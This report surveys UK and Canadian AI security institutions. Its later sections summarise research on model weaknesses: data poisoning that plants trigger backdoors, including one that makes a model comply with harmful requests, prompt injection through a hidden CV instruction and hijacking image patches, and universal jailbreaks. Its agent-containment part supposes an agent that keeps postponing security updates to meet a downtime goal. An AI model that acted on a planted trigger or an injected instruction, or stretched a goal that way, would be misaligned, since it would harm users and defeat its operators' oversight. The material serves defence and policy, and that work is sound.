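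AI supply chains are the easiest subject to follow through the whole process. Many organisations build on AI models that someone else trained, and an attacker could tamper with such a model before it reaches them. In 2024 the Turing Institute asked whether researchers could reconstruct a model's "family tree", and whether they could use changes in its files to tell ordinary retraining from a backdoor, a hidden trigger that data poisoning can plant. Oxford's Capacity Centre then took up supply chains as part of its LASR work.

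In April 2026 Cisco, Plexal and government partners presented a white paper on the subject after a year's collaboration. Dunne (2026) summarised its argument in *Securing the Future*. Engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular change in the code. An AI model's behaviour, however, comes from its training data, and without detailed records an organisation cannot easily tell poor data from deliberate poisoning. Checks before installation also go out of date quickly because developers keep updating their models. The paper therefore recommends continuous checks and a means to block or isolate any component that fails them. It offers a diagnosis and recommendations but no tested product, and it carries a disclaimer that its views may not be those of LASR or the government.

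The supply chain call for companies opened in March 2026. No published document describes these steps as one project, and LASR has not named a product that resulted from them.

McFadden said in May 2025 that Cisco would work with GCHQ and the NCSC, run challenges around the country and build a demonstrator in the North West of England. Dunne's account of the collaboration eleven months later covers the white paper but not the demonstrator. The demonstrator may have been delayed, or Cisco may have been describing a different part of the work.

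### The overlap with AISI

The day after the launch, the Telecoms.com article *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024) said that AISI "seems to cover a lot of the same ground as LASR". The two bodies do share subjects, and the remark is most accurate about their research grants.

The Turing Institute's 2024 call included safeguards against misuse and the reliability of tests for frontier models' hacking abilities, both of which are central to AISI. The Turing Institute also helped AISI deliver a grant programme that the government announced in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. AISI's later Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 a project, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. The Turing Institute's call had the same maximum, and an academic working on safeguards could reasonably have applied to either.

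The two bodies differ more in what they are for.

| | LASR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People who attack AI systems or use AI to attack others | Dangerous abilities of frontier models, misuse and loss of human control |
| Systems studied | Many kinds, from small models on sensors and phones to AI agents | Mainly frontier models |
| Usual results | University research, prototypes and commercial products | Model tests, and research on safeguards and control |

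LASR's 2025 programme on agents shows its concern with human attackers. Each of the programme's three problems comes with the question "What are the human-driven attack vectors?", meaning the routes by which a person could break in. AISI's research on misaligned AI starts from the possibility that the model itself causes the trouble, with no attacker involved. A company worried that a criminal might hijack its AI agent would find more help at LASR, while one worried that the agent might deceive its operators would do better to ask AISI.

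LASR's mission covers threats both to and from AI, but its early work seems to have focused more on protecting AI systems. The Turing Institute told applicants in 2024 that technical research on the cyber threat from AI would not be its main focus in the first year, because much of it was speculative and could be sensitive. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* likewise defines AI security as defending models, applications and connected systems against adversaries.

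Vallance told the Lords in January 2025 that AISI worked with LASR and the NCSC to understand how cyber security and AI security affect each other, "coordinating where there are shared objectives". He did not say how they divide the work on those objectives. Some duplication may be harmless, since two teams that study the same safeguard can check each other's results. It would be more wasteful if AISI and LASR funded similar short projects without consulting each other, and the published grant documents are not detailed enough to rule that out.

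### Published work and spending by late 2026

LASR has published little under its own name. Its *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* sets out three subjects (supply chains, agents and infrastructure) but lists no papers. In May 2026, the live opportunities section of LASR's home page still had placeholder Latin text under headings for the Turing Institute and Queen's Belfast. LASR Connect, the online community that Plexal set up for researchers and companies, has closed, and its address now leads to a portal for current participants.

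The website is therefore probably a poor guide to how much research LASR has funded. University researchers usually publish under their own names and mention funders only in the acknowledgements, so counting LASR's papers would mean searching those acknowledgements one by one. Some results may also be classified. The start-up programme is even harder to judge, because LASR describes the support that firms received but gives no figures for participants, sales or later investment.

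Ministers may also have become less interested in promoting LASR. In 2025 McFadden spoke about it in some detail in the government's main speech at CYBERUK, the annual national cyber security conference. A year later Jarvis praised AISI for testing Anthropic's Mythos model but did not mention LASR (*Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis, 2026). One speech is weak evidence, particularly as Cisco was presenting the LASR white paper at the same event.

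The spending record has similar gaps. Ministers announced £15.2 million, but LASR may have spent a different amount. The Integrated Security Fund spent £124.57 million on its "Cyber and Tech" programmes in 2024–25 and allocated £99 million to them for 2025–26 (Jarvis, 2025). LASR would account for only a small part of either figure, and neither set of accounts shows it separately. Jarvis's table also leaves out activity that is exempt from publication, and the fund withholds details of some sensitive programmes altogether. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the promised money has reached researchers, or whether LASR has received more in secret.

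## Canada's AI Safety Institute and the Cyber Centre

GCHQ and the NCSC are partners in LASR, but CSE has no comparable role in the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched CAISI in Montréal on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years (about £28 million at the time). The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists disinformation, cyber security breaches and election interference as examples of AI misuse.

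In the English text of that release, Champagne calls the new body "the Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". This is probably a translation error, because the French word *sécurité* means both safety and security. When Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name three months later, Canada kept the word in its English name.

### Three organisations and one budget

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is mainly an agreement among organisations that already existed. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) leads it through an office that oversees the research agenda and works with foreign partners. The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's research organisation, carries out projects the government requests. CIFAR gives grants to academics, who propose their own subjects.

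The academics get the larger share of the money. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, reported that C$27 million would go to CIFAR, which leaves C$23 million, or less than C$5 million a year, for the NRC's projects and ISED's office. That smaller sum probably has to fund most security research, since Brooks lists cyber security and national security as priorities for the NRC. CIFAR's programme took its first questions from the international AI safety report led by Yoshua Bengio, and was meant to extend Canadian research on subjects such as disinformation, health care and privacy.

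*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (*AI for All*), released by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) in June 2026, promised C$50 million to expand CAISI. Accounts differ on whether this is new money. *An Industrial Strategy for AI*, by the public affairs firm Counsel, traces the sum to the 2024 budget, which also paid for CAISI's launch. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing to help the AI minister answer questions in Parliament, lists the original C$50 million and then an "additional" C$50 million. ISED's officials were better placed to know, so CAISI's total is probably C$100 million, though they did not identify the budget for the second half.

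The official page of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) lists ISED as its lead but names no director, which makes it harder to tell who runs the institute from day to day. CIFAR's research programme has its own leaders. CIFAR planned for two co-directors to lead the expert council that guides its grants, but had not yet named them in late 2024. The co-directors' role covers only the academic programme, not the whole institute.

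### Projects, evaluations and the Cohere memorandum

CAISI had started 25 projects by late 2025, according to the figures in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025).

| Programme | Organisation | Projects | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-directed projects | NRC | 13 | Deepfake detection, safe robots, risks from autonomous AI agents, benchmarks for AI models |
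| Catalyst grants (June 2025) | CIFAR | 10 | Misinformation, models aligned with human values, safety in real-world use |
| Solution Networks (November 2025) | CIFAR | 2 | Synthetic content in the justice system, bias against dialects |

The institute had three research priorities for 2025–26: assessing the risks of AI systems, studying how they work and interact with the real world, and finding techniques to make them safer. ISED reported work on all three but did not say which projects belonged to which priority. The benchmarks clearly belong to risk assessment, for example, and the court project to the study of AI in the real world, because judges may soon have to decide whether a recording offered as evidence is genuine.

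The CIFAR grants are small. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported before the first round that CIFAR would fund up to six projects with as much as C$100,000 each. It funded ten, so if the limit stayed the same, the round cost no more than C$1 million of CIFAR's C$27 million. Solution Networks may account for more of the spending because they last longer and bring several researchers together.

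None of the published examples of the NRC's work concerns cyber security, although ministers had given it as a reason for the NRC's role. The omission may mean little, because ISED described only some of the 13 projects, and research on agents or benchmarks could easily include hacking tests. Still, the official record up to the end of 2025 contains very little on what CAISI has learned about AI and cyber attacks.

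CAISI's connection with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, is also unclear. The department's 2025 note cites a recent memorandum with Cohere as an example of CAISI's partnerships on safety research and testing. The department's 2026 note describes a memorandum of 19 August 2025 as a way to explore how AI tools could improve public services while keeping AI capacity in Canada. The dates suggest that both notes refer to the same agreement. If so, its main purpose is to help the government use AI, with safety research as a possible addition. Neither note mentions a test of a Cohere model, so the memorandum is weak evidence that CAISI can examine the company's products before release.

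The model evaluations that ISED has reported are joint exercises with institutes in other countries. The 2026 funding should pay for more, but official documents describe the planned work differently. The national strategy promises "transparent evaluations" of AI models, while a briefing note written days later refers to "transparency evaluations". The first phrase means evaluations whose methods and results outsiders can see, but the second might mean grading developers on how open they are, which would require much less technical work.

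CAISI has also begun to advise other evaluators. Its first blog post, published on 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the institute's launch, covers the information they should share about their tests. For example, a report that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks means little unless readers also know the version of the model, the tools it had and the number of attempts it could make. CAISI argues that clear and consistent reporting helps people understand results and use them responsibly. Also on 8 July, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) announced an agreement between CAISI and its Korean counterpart.

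### CSE's documented and assumed links to CAISI

CSE has no formal seat on the council that guides CIFAR's grants. Brooks listed its members as researchers and representatives from CIFAR, the NRC and the national AI institutes (the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton), with three places open to other experts. A separate Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group advises the government on CAISI's research priorities. ISED's 2026 note describes the group's work but does not list its members, so CSE could be one of them.

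Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) has made the clearest statement of interest in collaboration. It hopes to engage CAISI and the NRC on model tests, and its AI strategy sets a goal of partnerships with researchers at AI safety institutes. The strategy mentions CAISI by name, so CSE must have finished it around or after the institute's launch. The official accounts of CSE's and CAISI's work mention no joint tests or publications.

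Sami Khoury, then head of the Cyber Centre, told a parliamentary committee that the centre worked very closely with CSE's research branch on subjects including vulnerability research, data science and AI. He cited the 2023–24 threat assessment as the current one, so his testimony probably predates CAISI. It documents cooperation within CSE, which can therefore study AI security without help from a civil institute.

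Two recent government promises could bring the organisations together. *AI for All* includes a plan to work with "security and intelligence agencies" on research into fraud prevention, cyber defence and threat detection. The renewed partnership with Britain could also connect them through its Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting.

| Possible link | Public evidence | Still an assumption |
|---|---|---|
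| Choice of academic grants | CSE is not among the organisations on CIFAR's council | That CSE influences the choice informally |
| Model testing | CSE aims to engage CAISI and the NRC | That CSE staff have helped with a test |
| The NRC's security projects | Cyber security and national security are among the NRC's priorities | That CSE proposes or reviews projects |
| Research with security agencies | The government has promised it | That both CSE and CAISI take part |
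| Sensitive reports from allies | Britain and Canada will use Five Eyes channels | That CAISI's researchers see the reports |

Some of these assumptions are reasonable. It would be odd, for example, for the NRC to run a cyber security project without asking CSE's advice. But such advice can be given over the phone, which would leave no trace in a ministerial briefing.

### CSE's own plans for AI security

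In its strategy, CSE commits to using AI in its own intelligence and cyber security work, promoting responsible and secure AI across the federal government, and countering hostile uses of the technology. The second and third commitments are relevant to AI security research.

CSE wants to be known as Canada's centre of expertise for secure AI. The Cyber Centre is to provide advice, while CSE works with companies to strengthen their systems and learns from them in return. The threats that concern CSE include prompt injection, poisoned models and the recovery of training data, in which an attacker questions or examines a model to extract material from its training data. This last threat matters particularly to an intelligence agency because a model trained on secret reports could expose their contents even if the reports themselves stayed inside the agency.

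CSE expects AI to help its adversaries spread disinformation, automate fraud and build autonomous malware for attacks on critical infrastructure. It plans to develop tools to counter these threats and share intelligence about them with partners. It also aims to build capabilities that "reduce AI advantage in the hands of malicious actors". This wording is broad enough to cover a better malware detector, and perhaps also an operation to disable an attacker's computers.

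CSE also intends to continue, and perhaps expand, its basic research on AI to keep a scientific advantage over adversaries. It funds some university research through a grant programme with the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the federal body that funds academic science. Publishing results helps CAISI with its purpose of improving general understanding of AI risks, but CSE may have good reason to withhold the same results if it wants an advantage over other states.

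The strategy is a better guide to CSE's intentions than to the current state of AI. It says large language models "are not designed to be capable of reasoning", which is outdated now that frontier models help to find flaws in government systems. CSE promised to revise the strategy periodically, and it has good reason to do so, because an agency that underestimates models will also underestimate the attackers who use them. The strategy also sets research goals without budgets or deadlines, so outsiders will find it hard to judge progress.

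### Two sets of advice on AI agents

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) and CAISI both published advice on AI agents in 2026. The Cyber Centre posted *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) on its website in July. It wrote the guidance with the NCSC, the Australian and New Zealand cyber centres, and two American agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. All these co-authors except the last are signals intelligence agencies or parts of one.

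They ask organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also ask organisations to fit agents into their existing security arrangements and to consider simpler ways of handling a repetitive task, including dropping it if it has little value.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Attackers can exploit several of these, but an agent may also do harm without an attacker. The agencies give "minimize downtime for this server" as an example of a goal. An agent that pursued it too literally might keep postponing security updates, because most updates require a restart. Some agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a task, and the organisation then has to keep track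 of what each may do. The advice therefore covers much more than hostile outsiders, the threat signals agencies have most experience with.

Later in the year, CAISI published guidance on AI agent containment written by researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, according to the university's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. The guidance is a playbook for keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, and organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk. On 4 December, Kervin (2026) reported in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* that the federal recommendations cover ways to restrict agents' access and limit the damage if something goes wrong.

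In the earlier example, an agent finds a supplier's password while testing a single server. The company could restrict the agent's access with network rules that let it reach only that server, so the password would be useless. To limit the damage if those rules failed, the company could have the agent shut down automatically as soon as it contacted any other machine. Containment is attractive mainly because neither measure depends on the agent's good judgement.

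The two documents overlap, since the Cyber Centre and its partners also advise on how to design and operate agents, but these agencies set a stricter limit on the tasks agents should be given. A hospital that used an agent to handle patient records would be going against their advice, because the data are sensitive. Under CAISI's more flexible approach, the hospital might look for controls strong enough to match the risk. The agencies' rule is easier to follow and safer for an organisation with little expertise. CAISI's approach is probably more useful to organisations that will adopt agents anyway, provided they can judge their own risks accurately.

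### The British and Canadian arrangements compared

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Cabinet Office, with a named director | ISED, with no director named on the official page |
| Size | Over 100 technical staff; its predecessor started with £100 million | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million more promised in 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary access from leading companies | None mentioned on its official page or in ISED's two notes |
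| Closeness to the signals agency | GCHQ's director on the advisory board in 2023–24, a GCHQ official as interim director, joint work with the NCSC | CSE hopes to engage it |

The argument for putting an institute in the Cabinet Office is that it can reach senior decision-makers quickly and influence them. The Prime Minister acted within days on the warning that AISI's directors sent in November 2026. An office in an economic department is further from the Prime Minister. But ISED works closely with the companies and universities that build AI, and most of the people who need CAISI's advice work in organisations like these.

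ISED also promotes the industry that CAISI studies. In *AI for All*, the government aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and to help Canadian AI companies grow. ISED had signed up Cohere to improve public services, so a finding that a Cohere model was unsafe would be awkward for the department. AISI faced a similar tension when it was part of the science department. Its move to the Cabinet Office may have reduced the problem, although the Cabinet Office also wants the government to use more AI.

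The difference in size lies mostly in staff. At the 2024 exchange rate, CIFAR's C$27 million was worth about £15 million, close to the total that AISI gives for its own grants to outside researchers. Canada therefore supports academic work on a scale similar to Britain's, at least on paper, but has no in-house testing team comparable to AISI's. This emphasis on academic research suits a country with unusually strong universities. Forster (2026), in *Canada’s place at the AI frontier*, pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Richard Sutton, whose research in Canada shaped modern AI. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments likewise describe their partnership as combining Canadian research with British testing.

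Universities are less suited to urgent tests. A developer may give an institute only a short time with a model before release, and academics have students to teach and grants that commit them to other research. Few academics hold security clearances. Britain pays for a permanent team partly so that somebody is available to test a new model when it arrives.

That team needs access to the models to be useful, and Canada has little bargaining power to obtain it. Forster reported that private investment in AI in 2025 was US$4.3 billion in Canada and US$286 billion in the United States, where the best-known frontier developers are based. Canada also has no general AI law that could give CAISI a right of access. The government had already proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act when it launched the institute, but the bill failed in the previous Parliament, and Counsel thought in June 2026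 that ministers were unlikely to revive it. Ministers have instead promised to work with frontier companies.

CAISI could reasonably leave most tests of unreleased models to its allies. Each extra institution that holds such a model increases the risk of theft, and developers may not want to repeat similar tests for ten governments. However, this plan leaves Canada without results if its allies lose access to the models. In 2026, the US government reportedly barred testing bodies outside the United States, which would include Britain's, from using some models. Canada would be safer with its own small team that could test at least Cohere's models and those with published weights, which can be tested without anyone's permission.

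CSE's distance from CAISI lets academics publish without asking whether a result is secret, and lets foreign students join projects without a security clearance. The distance may be due more to CAISI's small size and short history than to principle, since CSE has written that it wants closer ties. Closer ties would help most in testing whether a model can break into a defended network, where Britain has the stronger arrangement. They would help much less with CAISI's research on dialects or on false evidence in court.

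## Experiments on the weaknesses of AI models and their safeguards

British public bodies have published research on how AI models fail, despite their closer ties to the country's signals agency. AISI and its partners have planted hidden behaviour in models and measured how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards. NCSC staff have mainly contributed arguments and advice on prompt injection and on how developers should handle reports of broken safeguards.

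### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers studying poisoning had usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker has to plant more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the number of documents matters more than the percentage. The team came mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

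The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a standard estimate of how much text makes the best use of a given amount of computing. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

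The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token of the output is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

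The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Since the training data grew in step with the model,

poisoned share = 420,000 ÷ (20 × number of parameters).

The numerator of that fraction is fixed, so a model twice as large has half the poisoned share. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would have needed to reach the older benchmark of 0.1%.

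| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

A determined attacker might manage even the larger numbers. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that worked on the largest model.

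The researchers tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the minimum needed to create a backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and could rise slightly with model size without showing in the final results. The training runs give finer evidence, because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through the data and the researchers could see how many a model had read when the backdoor took hold. That number was similar across model sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500 documents. The finding that the minimum is nearly constant therefore looks solid up to 13 billion parameters, but applying it to much larger frontier models is an extrapolation.

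The number of poisoned documents was also the main factor for other kinds of backdoor. In one experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, using poisoned documents to teach it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had read. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

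The team also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The trigger made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The model behaved normally without the trigger, and even with a similar but incorrect one, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. The team found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the company's public fine-tuning service.

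The study did not settle whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives later development, and earlier experiments by other groups were also inconclusive. When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They did not put a poisoned model through realistic safety training, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. A backdoor that makes an agent sabotage a particular task might need far more than 250 documents.

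In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The experiment concerned missing knowledge rather than a planted trigger, so it does not show how long backdoors last. It does suggest that checking the original training data is not enough when someone else can retrain the model. The LASR white paper on supply chains makes the same argument.

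The idea for the poisoning study seems to have come from the public institutes. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI and Oxford ran the early experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, while Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the work on Pythia and fine-tuning. The team used two publicly funded supercomputers, and DSIT helped pay for one of them, Isambard-AI.

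None of the researchers is employed by GCHQ or the NCSC. The paper thanks "His Majesty's Government" for its support without naming a department, so an agency may have helped in some way. The experiment needed no secret data, since the researchers used public text and wrote the poisoned documents themselves. Intelligence officers might have had more to offer on the choice of backdoor, because one that makes a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger is of limited use to a foreign spy.

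Publishing the result carried some risk, and the researchers withheld their code and data. They argued that publication favours the defender, because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the developer can then take its time searching the data and examining the model. This argument is persuasive for developers who keep good records of their data, but less so for a company that downloads a model from an unknown source.

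### Prompt injection and older flaws

In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warned that experienced security staff often mistake prompt injection for a familiar problem with a known solution.

Many websites query their databases in a language called SQL. On a carelessly built site, a visitor can type a database command into a box meant for a name, and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then treats the visitor's text only as data, even if it contains a command.

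A language model does not reliably separate instructions from data, because it processes the developer's instructions and a stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to give their own instructions priority, or scan for suspicious text. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder, but regards them as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He is most sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.

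If a defence stops 99.9% of malicious emails, an attacker who sends 10,000 can still expect about ten to succeed. A parameterised query would stop the equivalent SQL injection attack every time.

David C therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that with a language model they should assume the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage. One simple rule is that a model's permissions should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An AI office assistant that opened a stranger's email would then lose access to the user's private files while it dealt with the message. Ordinary software has to enforce this rule, because an attacker could trick the model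 into ignoring it.

Developers should also log what the model reads and does. Attackers often need several tries to perfect an injection, so a run of failed actions can reveal an attack. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Strict permissions would rule out some of the most useful applications, since many people want an assistant so that it can read their email and act on it.

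The article reports no experiment and concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. The argument seems right for current models, but it might not apply to a future design with a separate channel for instructions. It rests entirely on public material, including a protective design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich and a discussion on X that produced the permissions rule. The NCSC contributed an expert's time and its long experience of similar flaws. It probably also brought the argument to a wider audience, because many organisations that would never read a machine-learning paper follow NCSC advice. SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because so many websites had been built without defences. David C fears a similar wave of break-ins as companies add AI to nearly everything.

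### Research money and the search for LASR's papers

University researchers have tested related attacks. *MIP against Agent* (2025) describes malicious patches in images that can hijack an AI agent operating a computer. A filter that looked only for suspicious phrases would do little to stop such an attack. One of the researchers, Adel Bibi, had a grant from AISI, and another, Yarin Gal, held a government-funded fellowship administered by the Turing Institute.

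Gal also advised on the poisoning study and works at Oxford, one of LASR's partner universities, but neither paper credits LASR. Public money reaches the same few academics by several routes, so a post at a partner university is poor evidence that LASR paid for a particular experiment.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) lists no papers on its research page, which makes it harder to judge what it has added to work published in 2026 by Oxford, Queen's Belfast and the Turing Institute. The partners' entries on its website mostly describe intentions. In its entry, the government says it works with companies to turn research into "dual-use tools, techniques and capabilities", so some of the results may be more likely to reach a government user than a journal. A public list of funded projects and the papers that came from each would resolve much of the uncertainty at little cost.

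### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

AISI's role is much clearer in its tests of safeguards, which its own staff carry out. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of specialists in attacks on machine learning who work with companies voluntarily to inform governments and help the companies fix the weaknesses the team finds.

The testers look for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer that its developer has forbidden, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. A jailbreak counts as a strong result only if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and still its latest, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

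Some safeguards took much more work to break than others. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Developers had meanwhile trained models to reason about their refusals, added real-time monitoring of conversations, and begun fixing known jailbreaks faster.

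The fortyfold figure comes from only two models and from the subject that companies defend most heavily. The first expert could reuse somebody else's discovery, so part of the difference may reflect what happened to be public at the time. The figure also measures an expert's time, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Even after a successful jailbreak, the model's answer might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

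But the same report found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent models. A model's safeguards could hold for hours on biology but fail much sooner on another subject. Safeguards on open-weight models failed quickly, since users can remove them.

Safeguards also do not automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the rest to the effort developers put into their defences. If that is correct, developers with weaker defences could make considerable progress by copying what their competitors already do.

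In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes its own measure, hours of expert work, harder to interpret. That measure is sensible while people search for the jailbreaks, but the cost of computing may matter more once software can do it.

AISI also found jailbreaks in two OpenAI models it tested in 2026. In its spring evaluation of GPT-5.5, testers needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor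 time to search for such jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that testers reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Comparing the six hours for GPT-5.5 with the seven hours in the trends report gives only suggestive evidence that cyber safeguards have caught up with biological ones, because the models, the requests and possibly the testers were different.

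FAR.AI, a non-profit safety organisation, uses a different measure, the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, of four models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. These results confirm AISI's point about uneven defences. They also depend heavily on the test, as other researchers have obtained help with cyber attacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

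Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the most recent figures for the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 1.4% chance per attempt, someone who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts are not independent, and developers can ban a user who keeps trying, but the calculation shows why companies need to watch for repeated attempts as well as improve refusals.

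In these tests, AISI supplied the staff and methods, and the companies supplied the models and, for GPT-5.5, the list of forbidden requests. A signals intelligence agency could help most with that list, but there is no public evidence that one has. AISI can measure trends only in the models it receives. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

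### Reporting broken safeguards like software flaws

If testers keep finding jailbreaks, developers need a way for outsiders to report them. The NCSC and AISI have proposed borrowing one from cyber security, where someone who finds a software flaw can report it privately to the maker, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish the finding. Some companies also pay a reward, known as a bug bounty.

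In September 2025, Kate S, the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research, and Robert Kirk, an AISI scientist who also advised on the poisoning study, set out the idea of inviting reports of ways around an AI model's safeguards. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the idea as joint work with the NCSC. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that a developer clearly define what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

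The NCSC's contribution is unusually clear here. It supplied much of the framework, and Professional Security traced the proposal to the centre's own research and its existing toolkit for reporting software flaws. AISI supplied much of the evidence about models, drawn from testing safeguards and judging a public contest in attacking AI agents. The NCSC advises reporting flaws, although its parent agency sometimes keeps them secret.

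The comparison with software is weakest for repairs. A programmer can often correct the faulty code and show that the flaw has gone, but a developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, since a quick repair can be worth making even if it does not last. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so there may be no useful repair to make.

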